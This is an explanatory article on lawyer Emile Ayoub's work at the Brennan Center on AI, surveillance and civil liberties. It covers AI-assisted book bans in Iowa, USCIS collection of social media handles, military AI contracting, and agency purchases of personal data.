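# Emile Ayoub on AI, civil liberties and national security

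## Who is Emile Ayoub, and what has he written?

Emile Ayoub is a lawyer who works on government surveillance and how technology affects civil rights and civil liberties. He is senior counsel in the Liberty and National Security Program of the Brennan Center for Justice at NYU School of Law, a nonpartisan legal research and advocacy institute. Since 2023 he has written about school officials who use AI to comply with book bans, federal agencies that buy personal data, immigration officers who read applicants' social media, and the Pentagon's spending on AI. In most of this work, he worries that software and bulk data make it cheap for the government to watch people and sort what they say, while many of the legal limits on doing so date from a time when it was expensive.

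According to his author page at Just Security, an online forum on national security law, Ayoub earned a BA at UCLA and a law degree, magna cum laude, at the UC Irvine School of Law. He clerked for Judge Roslynn Mauskopf of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York and was a litigation associate at the law firm Milbank. He also worked as a digital rights consultant and lecturer in UC Irvine's International Justice Clinic. He joined the Brennan Center as counsel and was senior counsel by early 2026, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026).

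### How the program works

The program seeks national security policies "that respect constitutional values and the rule of law", according to Elizabeth Goitein's biography at Just Security. Ayoub has written with both Goitein and Faiza Patel, whom Just Security identifies as senior directors of the program. The Brennan Center calls itself "part think tank, part advocacy group", and its lawyers split their time between research and advocacy.

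Some of the program's work is written for Congress. In *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, her written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Goitein (2022) argued that technology had radically shifted the balance of power between the government and the people over privacy. The program also distributes short briefing papers, including one on government purchases of personal data (Brennan Center, 2026) that ends with Goitein's and Ayoub's email addresses for questions.

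Much of the rest concerns government forms. When a federal agency wants to add a question to a form, it has to publish a notice and take public comments. Ayoub described one case to Malleck (2026) in *How USCIS Aims to Expand Social Media Surveillance of Immigrants*, an interview for the New York news site Documented. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for work permits, green cards and citizenship, wanted applicants' social media handles. The Brennan Center (2025) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University objected together on May 5, 2025. USCIS opened a second comment period, and the Brennan Center (2025) and the Knight Institute objected again in October. The plan then went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies and approves their forms. OMB approved it in February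 2026, and the approval runs until February 28, 2027.

The Brennan Center and 41 other organizations opposed an earlier version during the first Trump administration. OMB rejected it in 2021, after Joe Biden took office, because the government had not shown that the handles were useful enough to justify their costs. The arguments against the plan seem to have changed much less between the two attempts than the administration considering them. Such comments seem unable to block a plan on their own, but a sympathetic official can use their arguments later.

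Five days after Ayoub published his analysis of the USCIS plan, Brown (2026) quoted it at length in *The Government Wants Your Posts Before It Grants You Papers*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

### What he has published

Just Security lists four items under Ayoub's name, and the Brennan Center has published at least three more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) credits him and Goitein with a February 2024 piece on closing the "data broker loophole". Critics use that name for agencies buying data that would otherwise require a warrant, court order or subpoena. The analysis of the USCIS plan appeared in English as the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026) and in Spanish, under Ayoub's byline, as *La administración Trump recopilará los nombres de usuarios de las redes sociales* (2026).

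| Date | Work | By | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | "Is Meta Up for the Challenge Now That It's Reinstated Trump?" | Patel and Ayoub | Just Security |
| October 3, 2023 | "Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous" | Ayoub and Patel | Just Security |
| October 27, 2023 | "The Dangers of Using AI to Ban Books" (podcast) | Ayoub, with Paras Shah, Tiffany Chang, Michelle Eigenheer and Clara Apt | Just Security |
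| February 13, 2024 | "Closing the Data Broker Loophole" | Ayoub and Goitein | Brennan Center |
| May 24, 2024 | "Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information" | Ayoub | Just Security |
| February 18, 2026 | "Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants and U.S. Citizens" | Ayoub | Brennan Center |
| March 2026 | "The Business of Military AI" | Toh and Ayoub | Brennan Center |

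In the oldest piece, Patel and Ayoub asked whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was ready to police Donald Trump. Meta had suspended his accounts after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol and let him back in early 2023, promising heavier penalties if he broke its rules again. The article differs a little from the later work because it concerns a company's power over speech, and a private company may remove speech that the government may not. Seven months later, they wrote about public officials and library books.

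### The report on military AI

Ayoub wrote his longest work on AI with Amos Toh, a colleague in the program who was previously the senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch. Toh and Ayoub start with military contracts. In fiscal 2025, Palantir, which sells software for merging and analyzing data, earned $903 million from the military, and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, earned $912 million, while Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. But the two newcomers are growing fast. Between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's median annual growth in defense revenue was 143 percent, and Palantir's was 54 percent.

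Toh and Ayoub estimate that the cost of the military's AI-related programs in autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". The estimate draws on forecasts and contract ceilings, and a ceiling can be far higher than what the military actually spends. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, for example, has a ceiling of $10 billion, of which the Army had committed $71 million by Toh and Ayoub's count.

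Much of their argument is about price. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a contractor without real competitors must certify its costs, so that the government knows them when it negotiates. Congress has since raised the contract size that triggers this duty from $100,000 to $10 million. It also exempts "commercial" goods, a category that since the 1990s has included military technology that is merely "of a type" that civilians buy. The Pentagon has applied the exemption to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets. Critics of the 1962 law reply that its paperwork slows contracts and deters new companies. Toh and Ayoub answer that contractors track these costs anyway and can bill the government for the cost of complying, and they would lower the threshold to $750,000. Neither side counts the companies that the paperwork keeps away,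 a number that matters to the dispute about as much as the overcharging does.

Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow. Soldiers did so 84 percent of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time. These results are old for this field, and current systems may do far better; Toh and Ayoub expect some improvement. Their point about human oversight is less dated. Operators under time pressure tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, so human approval of a strike may not be a real check. Better accuracy could even worsen the problem, since people have less reason to second-guess a system that is usually right.

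The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, permits weapons that select and attack targets on their own if senior officials confirm that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had been required to go through this review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons, currently 268 systems.

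Secrecy makes all of this hard to verify. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, calls AI inside national security agencies a "double black box" because outsiders cannot see what the agencies do and nobody can easily see how the AI reaches its output. Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the vendor's, since companies that keep the rights to their software can limit what even the Pentagon may inspect. The report also connects with Ayoub's work on purchased data, because some of what the military feeds into these systems comes from data brokers, which gather personal data, often from apps and websites, and sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has bought smartphone location data.

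### Orders, memos and statutes

Toh and Ayoub want Congress to write safeguards for military AI into statute because most of the existing rules come from the executive branch, which can undo them on its own.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It has legal force only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it, and the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office.

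An OMB memo ranks below the orders and statutes it tells agencies how to carry out. Agencies have to comply with it, but a person harmed when an agency ignores a memo can rarely sue over the memo itself, and OMB can replace it without a vote in Congress. OMB's 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI lasted about a year before OMB replaced it. If a statute requires OMB to issue guidance, though, that requirement remains even when OMB replaces a memo.

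Presidents also issue national security memoranda, which direct the defense and intelligence agencies. Biden signed one on AI in 2024, and in March 2026 the Trump administration was still deciding how to change it. Statements of principle are even weaker. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Principles of 2020 are not legally binding. When the department's Defense Innovation Unit turned them into worksheets for contractors, it found that contractors tended to leave out basic details of how their algorithms worked. The unit took its guidelines off its website in 2025.

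A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. It binds later presidents until Congress changes it, and courts can enforce it. Statutes are therefore slow to pass or repeal, though Congress can also weaken one gradually by amendment, as it did with the 1962 pricing law.

### Which positions are his own

The military report also contains Ayoub's signed work on federal AI policy. In it, he and Toh criticize the 2024 national security memorandum at length, arguing that it is weaker in several respects than OMB's parallel rules for civilian agencies. They mention Executive Order 14110 only in passing, as the memorandum's origin and, in a passage on the tech industry's influence, as a rule that Trump repealed in line with the industry's interests. No article under Ayoub's name deals mainly with that order, with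 OMB's 2024 memo (M-24-10) or with the public inventories in which civilian agencies list their uses of AI. Other lawyers in the program also cover AI, including Toh and Ivey Dyson, whose Just Security biography lists it as one of her subjects.

Several other documents belong to the Brennan Center or to a coalition. The Brennan Center is one of four lead organizations on EPIC's *Joint Comment Regarding OMB’s Request for Information*, from December 2024. It filed the two comments on the USCIS plan jointly with the Knight Institute. Ayoub said "we" when Malleck asked about those two comments, so he plainly supports them, but that does not make him their author.

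The Brennan Center's unsigned work can differ in substance from work Ayoub has signed. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), which has no byline, says the Pentagon "has allocated" $75 billion or more to military AI since 2016. Toh and Ayoub wrote only that costs "could surpass" that sum.

### The constitutional background

Ayoub's arguments rest mainly on two amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourth forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It often requires the police to get a warrant first, by persuading a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court applied this to FBI agents who had recorded a man's calls from outside a public phone booth. The amendment protected him, even though the agents had not entered his property, because he could reasonably expect the calls to be private.

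Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a third party such as a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018 for the location history that phone companies hold. EPIC (2026) argues that agencies now use the doctrine as a loophole, buying from brokers what they would need a warrant to demand directly. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who compares this to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key. The comparison assumes that location data in a broker's hands still deserves the protection of a locked home, which is the point in dispute.

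The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or suppress speech, and the Supreme Court has read it to protect anonymity and association as well. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), it refused to let Alabama force the civil rights group to hand over its membership list, because exposure would have led to reprisals and driven members away.

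Alabama had not banned anyone from joining the NAACP, but a demand for names can do damage by itself if people fall silent or stay away to protect themselves. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Ayoub makes the same argument about social media handles. He told Malleck that people who must give them to the government have to "either risk retaliation for their online activity, or self-censor".

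## What does he say about officials who use software to judge speech?

Ayoub has written about school administrators who decide which library books to remove and immigration officers who decide whether an applicant's posts count against them. He objects first to the vague rules these officials apply, which he thinks push cautious officials to act against too much speech even without software. In his view, software then makes it quicker to do so and easier to present the result as neutral.

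### The Iowa library books

In May 2023, Iowa's legislature passed Senate File 496, which requires public schools to remove library books that describe or depict a sex act, from kindergarten through twelfth grade. Jensen (2026), a critic of the law, notes in *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* that the Bible and other religious texts are exempt. In Just Security's October 2023 podcast *The Dangers of Using AI to Ban Books*, Ayoub stressed that the incentives are lopsided. A school that keeps a forbidden book risks penalties, including the loss of teachers' licenses, but a school that removes too many books faces no penalty. Administrators in Urbandale listed 374 books for removal, including *Catch-22*, and cut the list to 64 after public pressure.

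The Mason City school district used ChatGPT to help decide which books to remove from its libraries. According to School Library Journal's *Iowa District Removes 19 Books*, administrators compiled a list of commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act", and they removed the book if the answer was yes. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reported that the list had about 50 titles, of which the district removed 19.

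Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent in charge, argued that her staff could not read every book in the catalog. Hagy (2023) quotes her in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* as saying, "We have more important things to do". Exman also thought that a question about sex acts was "more objective" than the law's broader standard of age-appropriateness. She later called the law "misguided" and "destructive" in The New York Times and wrote that she had used AI "to try to keep books", according to techyes' *About that school district that banned books using ChatGPT*, a copy of an item from The Verge.

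Most of the narrowing came from asking about only 50 titles, which takes no AI, so the difference between 19 and 374 supports her less than it seems to. A few librarians could also have skimmed 50 books over a summer.

### Why a chatbot makes a vague law worse

Ayoub and Patel criticized the district's method in Just Security's *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*. Their first complaint is that ChatGPT's answers were unreliable. Administrators gave it the book's title but not its text. The chatbot based its answer on patterns in its training data, which for a much-challenged novel probably included many complaints about it. When journalists repeated the question, they got different answers from the district's, and asking again produced contradictory answers.

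Ayoub counted three books with no sex acts among the 19: *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, *Friday Night Lights* and *The Kite Runner*. The last is debatable, because a rape is central to its plot, so even Exman's "more objective" question evidently needed some judgment.

According to the article, she caught the mistakes when she reviewed the results. On the podcast, Ayoub said the district corrected its answer on *Friday Night Lights* after the author, Buzz Bissinger, complained publicly.

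Ayoub and Patel also draw on social media companies' experience with sexual content. Software is good at finding known images of child sexual abuse because it compares each upload with a database of digital fingerprints, and context does not matter. Context matters a great deal when software judges nudity. Meta's software once removed a post showing breast cancer symptoms, although the company's policy allowed such images. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions, warned that such errors would disproportionately affect women. In a separate test, image classifiers labeled the National Cancer Institute's pictures of a breast exam as explicitly sexual. These examples involve software that sorts pictures, so they are only weak evidence about a chatbot's answers on novels. Ayoub and Patel acknowledged that research on bias in generative AI was at an early stage.

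They worried about scale because a new Texas law required nearly 300 booksellers to rate the sexual content of every title they sold to schools. If software misjudged only 1 percent of titles, they wrote, schools could lose hundreds of books. A federal appeals court upheld a block on the rating requirement in January 2024.

The complaint about reliability is weaker now, because a current model can process a whole novel and quote the passages behind its answer for a librarian to check. The complaint about accountability holds up better, because even a better model would not settle what "age-appropriate" means. Ayoub and Patel feared that officials would "hide behind a veneer of objectivity" by making a contested choice and then attributing it to the software. They also noted that the wording of a question can change which books a chatbot flags, so the person who writes the question is still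 making the choice.

The practice has spread since then. The chief executive of Bookmarked, which sells book-screening software for $2 to $3 per student a year, told K-12 Dive that the company works with at least 150 Texas school districts. Ayoub expected school officials and booksellers to turn to AI. People who file complaints also use it, though he did not mention them. 404 Media describes a tool called BLOCKADE that runs books through commercial chatbot models and produces a "risk profile" for activists to attach to a formal challenge. If writing complaints becomes almost effortless, districts will have more reason to automate their answers.

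### What the courts did with the Iowa law

Publishers, authors and students sued over the law. Stephen Locher, a federal trial judge in Iowa, blocked the book provision in December 2023. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted his order in August 2024 but rejected Iowa's main argument, as Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024) explains. Iowa had claimed that a school's choice of library books is the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict.

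Locher blocked the provision again in March 2025. In his order, quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Once Again a Federal Judge Blocks a Book Banning Law in Iowa* (2025), he found that the removals had "stigmatized" the authors and publishers. Two months later he blocked another part of the law in a separate case brought on behalf of students. The Eighth Circuit lifted both orders on April 6, 2026, because it thought neither challenge was likely to succeed, according to Little Village, an Iowa magazine. The judges wrote that students have no First Amendment right to "access books of their choosing at taxpayer expense", as quoted in *Eighth Circuit*, an article on the conservative legal site Legal Insurrection.

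Those rulings concern temporary orders, so they do not settle whether the law is constitutional. A lawyer for the students told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that the fight was not over. Meanwhile, Iowa can enforce the law, and by September lawmakers had a proposal that Jensen thinks would speed up removals. Ayoub and Patel called broad book bans a threat to free speech. If the Eighth Circuit's view holds, their objection in Iowa will be more about policy than the Constitution, and how carefully each school applies the law will matter more.

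### The USCIS plan, step by step

Immigration officials have looked at social media for over a decade, according to AP's *U.S. immigration officials look to expand social media data collection*. But USCIS lacked a list of each applicant's accounts. During Trump's first term, its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), asked to collect applicants' handles, which it calls "social media identifiers". OMB rejected the request in April 2021.

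OMB took its test from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to show that the information it wants has "practical utility". The regulations define this as "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness". OMB told DHS that any similar proposal would have to pass this test, with "social" costs counted as well as monetary ones.

USCIS tried again on March 5, 2025, citing Executive Order 14161, a call for stricter vetting of foreigners that Trump signed on his first day back in office. The first comment period drew 1,186 comments and the second, in September, drew 20. In the first round, the Brennan Center (2025) and the Knight Institute criticized, among other things, the agency's estimate that the new questions would take less than five minutes. By the second round, USCIS had raised the estimate to about 40 minutes for most forms. USCIS put the total at 3.2 million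 hours a year in its filing to OMB, *Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s) on Immigration Forms* (2025).

OMB's approval on February 11, 2026, was a "generic clearance", which lets USCIS add the questions to many forms without justifying each one separately. OMB says in its own guidance that this route is suitable for collections that are voluntary, low-burden and uncontroversial, such as customer surveys. The Brennan Center and the Knight Institute had argued in October that the plan was none of these.

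USCIS expects 3,468,668 responses a year on nine forms. Most will come from people seeking a green card (about 1.06 million), a travel document (1.01 million) or citizenship (910,000). Asylum seekers and refugees must also answer. Ayoub also includes people seeking work authorization, but the standard work permit application is not among the nine forms. Some applicants must list relatives' accounts too. For example, a person who got a two-year green card through marriage must give the handles of their spouse and children when applying to make it permanent, even if those relatives are US citizens.

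Applicants must list every account they have used in the past five years, including deleted accounts and ones they ran for a business or club. USCIS names 27 services as examples, including Facebook, Reddit, LinkedIn and messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It does not ask for passwords, and it says officers may look only at posts the account holder has made public. It will not deny an application solely because someone leaves the question blank, but it warns that a blank may "delay or make it impossible" to decide the case. A deliberate lie can make a person ineligible for admission to the country.

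### Do his objections hold up against the government's case?

Ayoub's strongest argument is that the social media handles have little proven use. He told Malleck that the Knight Institute had obtained, through a public records request, emails in which officials said the process added "no value". According to his article for the Brennan Center, the phrase comes from a 2021 review of the handles that the State Department collects on visa forms, so it does not refer to the USCIS forms.

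In 2016, DHS reported on four trials of social media screening for refugees. In three of them, the accounts showed no clear link to national security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats. In the fourth, DHS reported no "derogatory information". But a 2017 report by the department's inspector general found that its pilots had no criteria for measuring success, which makes them poor evidence for either side. USCIS's filing contains no figures on how often social media handles have exposed a fraud or a threat. Since the law puts the burden of proof on the agency, the lack of evidence should count against it.

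The government's best argument is that an officer who has an applicant's handles is less likely to blame them for a namesake's posts. Officers already search for applicants online, and USCIS says that matching an account to the right person takes a lot of work. Public posts can also support an honest applicant's claims. Ayoub does not address this argument in his article or in the interview. Defenders of screening also make a broader claim. *Trump Admin To Collect Immigrants’ Social Media Handles*, a sympathetic news report from the Daily Caller News Foundation, suggests that the plan could help law enforcement detect extremist activity.

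USCIS also argues that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for what they knowingly show the public. That argument holds for a post under someone's own name. But the Identity Project, a civil liberties group, points out in *OMB gives blanket approval for USCIS social media surveillance* (2026) that when an account is pseudonymous, the post is public but its author's identity is not. An asylum seeker who criticizes a foreign government under a false name would have to tell DHS that the account is theirs. The Supreme Court's decisions protecting anonymous speech seem more relevant here than the Fourth Amendment.

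Ayoub's claim that the plan violates federal privacy law is plausible for some applicants. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from keeping records of how citizens and green card holders exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person expressly authorizes the record or it falls within an authorized law enforcement activity. USCIS answered the objection mainly by quoting the provision and asserting that it complies. The Identity Project complained that the agency summarized the public comments accurately but did not engage with them, and it suspects a chatbot wrote the summary.

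USCIS could make a better argument from consent, because applicants must sign a statement authorizing it to use their public posts. But consent means less when a green card depends on it, and relatives whose handles appear on a form may not have signed anything. Still, this part of the act does not protect asylum seekers or other applicants who are not yet permanent residents.

DHS keeps a person's immigration file until 100 years after their birth, even if they become a citizen, and it can share the file with other agencies and foreign governments.

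The complaint about vague standards is harder for the government to answer. The 2025 executive order tells agencies to screen for "hostile attitudes" toward American culture and institutions. In April 2025, USCIS said it would look for "antisemitic activity" and "anti-Americanism" online. In August it told officers to treat support for such views as "an overwhelmingly negative factor" when they have discretion over a case, but it did not define the terms concretely.

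In its filing, USCIS promises not to reject anyone over social media unless the information bears on the legal requirements or on "the authority to deny based on discretion". The second exception weakens the promise considerably, because officers are supposed to weigh "anti-American" views when they use their discretion. Ayoub adds that social media can reveal a person's religion or sexual orientation, which increases the risk of bias even when an officer is not looking for that information.

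Self-censorship is hard to measure, but there is some evidence for it. The Brennan Center and the Knight Institute cite a study in which even people who said they had nothing to hide were likely to censor themselves once they knew the government was watching. People can also be penalized for what their friends post. In 2019, border officials turned away a Lebanese student on his way to Harvard because of his friends' political posts, which he had not engaged with.

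In September 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* that two cabinet secretaries had targeted pro-Palestinian noncitizens for deportation to frighten others into silence. That case concerned deportations, and an older suit by the Brennan Center and the Knight Institute concerns visa forms, so neither directly tests the USCIS questions. USCIS will need new OMB approval to keep asking them after February 2027.

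### Where AI comes in

The argument about AI appears in the joint comments on the USCIS plan, not in Ayoub's article or interview about it. The comments cite reports that DHS is expanding its use of automated tools to analyze posts, and they predict that DHS will use those tools on the new handles. USCIS describes trained staff reading posts and refers only vaguely to "internal and external data analysis".

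The workload makes the prediction believable. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 3.47 million responses, the job would take about 870 people working full time. DHS concluded in 2016 that mass screening was a poor use of staff because people had to review the posts by hand. Language models remove much of that manual work, which removes one of the practical limits on mass screening.

The State Department has publicly gone further. It promised to use AI in its "Catch and Revoke" program to screen visa holders' social media for supposed "pro-Hamas" activity, according to a July 2025 Brennan Center review by Ayoub's colleagues Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Naz Balkam. Visa holders have already been vetted and may be living in the country, so someone wrongly flagged could lose a job or a degree.

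The joint comments give several examples of bad automated judgments. Officials purging diversity programs flagged posts about the *Enola Gay*, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, because of the word "gay". Instagram's translation software added "Palestinian terrorist" to some users' profiles. A current language model would be unlikely to repeat the first error, which came from simple word matching, but sarcasm, slang and quotation are harder to judge, especially across dozens of languages.

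Even a very accurate tool would have trouble with numbers like these. Suppose that 3 million people apply and 300 of them are real threats, and that the software catches 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats (300) | 270 | 30 |
| Everyone else (2,999,700) | 29,997 | 2,969,703 |

The software produces 270 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged person in 100 is a threat. It would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent applicant in 10,000 to produce no more false alarms than correct ones.

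A defender of screening could reply that a flag only starts a human review. About one in 112 flagged applicants is a threat, compared with one in 10,000 applicants overall, which helps an investigator with limited time. But this works only if reviewers are willing to clear more than 99 percent of the people flagged, under rules that tell them to weigh some opinions very heavily. The reply also assumes that everyone agrees on what a threat is. Investigators can eventually learn whether someone planned an attack, but no later event will show whether a sarcastic post expressed a "hostile attitude", so nobody could calculate the software's error rate for that.

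## Why does he want to stop agencies buying personal data?

Ayoub wants Congress to close the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Hardly anyone knows which agencies have bought their phone's location history, whereas green card applicants at least know that USCIS is asking for their social media handles.

### One location record, two routes

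Suppose a woman visits a psychiatrist with her phone in her bag. Her phone company has a record of the cell towers her phone connected to. A weather app may also have logged her coordinates, along with an advertising identifier, a code that lets marketers recognize her phone across apps.

The FBI needs a warrant to demand location records from a phone company. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about seven days of cell-tower records. It was less clear whether the rule covered a single afternoon until June 2026, when the Court extended it to short periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Faiza Patel, Ayoub's co-author on the book-ban article, describes the ruling in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). The justices reasoned that even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

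The government can get the weather app's record without a judge's approval. The app's owner sells it to a data broker, which combines it with records from other apps and sells an agency access to the combined data. An analyst can then pick out the phones that were at the psychiatrist's address that afternoon and follow one of them to the house where it stays overnight.

A 1986 law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. It does not mention data brokers, which barely existed at the time. *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, an unsigned Brennan Center briefing paper that lists Goitein and Ayoub as contacts, explains that a company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can then sell it to an agency.

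Agencies defend their purchases by reading *Carpenter* narrowly. Ayoub (2024) writes in *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* that they say the ruling covers only historical cell-tower records and applies only when the government forces a company to hand them over. *Chatrie* seems to weaken the first claim, but it also concerned compelled disclosure, so the second is still open.

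The distinction between forcing and buying has some logic, since nobody is coercing a broker that wants to sell. But the privacy at stake is the woman's, and she has no say in either transaction. Ayoub writes that buying location data violates "the spirit of the Court's ruling, if not its letter". He therefore concedes that the practice may not break the ruling as written, which helps explain why he looks to Congress for a remedy.

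Federal agencies buy personal data in large quantities. According to the Brennan Center, ICE recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people, and the National Security Agency (NSA) buys records of Americans' internet activity, including who communicates with whom inside the country. Citing a 2020 Motherboard report, Patel writes that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The DHS inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments the law requires.

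### What he thinks of the intelligence agencies' rules

In January 2022, a working group warned the Director of National Intelligence that nobody in the intelligence community knew exactly what commercially available information the agencies had bought or how they were using it. This is data that anyone, including the government, can buy. The director's office (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, declassified the group's report in June 2023.

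ODNI responded in May 2024 with common rules, the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The rules begin with nine principles for all purchased data. For example, agencies may not use it to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to act against someone "based solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights. Ayoub calls these "worthy principles" but points out that some only restate constitutional requirements.

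Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" data. A dataset counts as sensitive if the agency buys it, or gets it through something like a free trial, and expects it to contain either of the following:

- a "substantial volume" of information that identifies "US persons", a category that includes citizens and green card holders
- more than a minimal amount of data about sensitive traits, such as health, religion, finances or political opinions, or about activities that reveal a person's "pattern of life", associations or exercise of their rights

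Newspapers and public records are exempt, as are small samples that an agency examines before deciding whether to buy. Data for research and development is exempt under certain conditions.

An agency's head, or a senior official acting for the head, must approve each purchase of sensitive data. The other main duties leave agencies a lot of room:

| What the agency must do | How much room it has |
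|---|---|
| Involve privacy officials and lawyers in the purchase | Only as far as "operational security considerations" allow |
| Find out where the data came from | Only "to the extent feasible" |
| Weigh the data's value against the privacy risks before buying | In an emergency, it can buy first and do this promptly afterward |
| Protect the data | It decides whether extra safeguards are necessary, and which ones |
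| Report its purchases to ODNI every year | It can hold back details to protect "intelligence sources and methods" |

Ayoub gives the most credit to the last of these duties, together with ODNI's promise to report to the public every two years. If agencies carried out the rules faithfully, he wrote, the public and Congress would learn much more than before. ODNI published its first report in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls the report short but says it has new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some figures on spending. He also points out that federal law enforcement now lags far behind the intelligence agencies on disclosure.

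Ayoub mostly objects to the discretion the rules leave to agencies. The definition of sensitive data does not list location, biometric data, web browsing or communications metadata (records of who contacted whom and when). It also gives no number for a "substantial volume". Two agencies could disagree about whether the stricter rules apply to the same dataset. They would have to report the disagreement to ODNI, but the rules don't determine which one is right.

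He is a little too harsh on the framework on two points. Its glossary does define phone location data as personally identifiable information if the data covers "an extended period of time" and an agency could trace it to a person, so a large dataset of that kind should count as sensitive. Ayoub also writes that agencies may "waive" the procedures in an emergency, but the framework requires them to record their reasons and complete the steps promptly after the purchase.

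Neither correction affects his main objection, that the framework puts no kind of data off limits. He argues that Congress or the courts have already decided that the government needs legal process for some records, and that an agency should not "replace the judgment of Congress and the courts with its own balancing test". EPIC's *ODNI Releases Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) makes the same criticism, that the rules do not restrict which types of data an agency may buy. For location data from apps, though, Ayoub's argument assumes that *Carpenter* settled more than it did. The Court decided what the government may demand from a phone company, and agencies deny that the ruling applies to purchases.

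The framework has outlasted the administration that wrote it. ODNI reissued it as Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum 504 (01), with the same definition of sensitive data, and in May 2026 the U.S. Space Force issued guidance to comply with it. ODNI has also been planning a single portal for purchased data, according to contract documents that The Intercept (2025) reviewed. A portal could make it easier to track what the agencies have, which was the problem in 2022, and it would also make the data easier for all of them to use.

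### What Congress would forbid

Ayoub and the Brennan Center paper support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain data about people in the United States and Americans abroad, including location data and communications records that the 1986 law protects. It also covers data illegitimately scraped (copied in bulk by software) from websites.

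Agencies could still get the same information with a warrant, court order or subpoena. In the example of the psychiatrist, the FBI could get a warrant for the woman's location but could not buy it. An advertiser could still buy it, because the bill applies only to the government.

The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026, according to Patel. The Brennan Center also backs the purchase limits in a third bill, the Security and Freedom Enhancement Act, and cites a poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported requiring a warrant for such purchases.

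The broader bill also covers purchases that mix Americans' data with foreigners' data. A file of phone locations from around the world is not sorted by nationality, so an agency that wants data on foreigners may be unable to avoid buying data on Americans. As Ayoub explains, the bill would allow some of these purchases if the agency cannot identify or remove the Americans' data beforehand, but would strictly limit how much of it the agency could keep and use. Since so much commercial data is mixed, the exception could cover many of the purchases the bill is supposed to stop. The bill's value would then depend heavily on how well agencies followed those limits.

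### The 2026 fight over Section 702

Supporters of a purchase ban have tried to attach it to a bill renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress has a stronger reason to pass that bill because Section 702, unlike most surveillance laws, expires unless Congress renews it. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the coming expiry was a "rare and vital opportunity" to reverse the drift toward warrantless surveillance.

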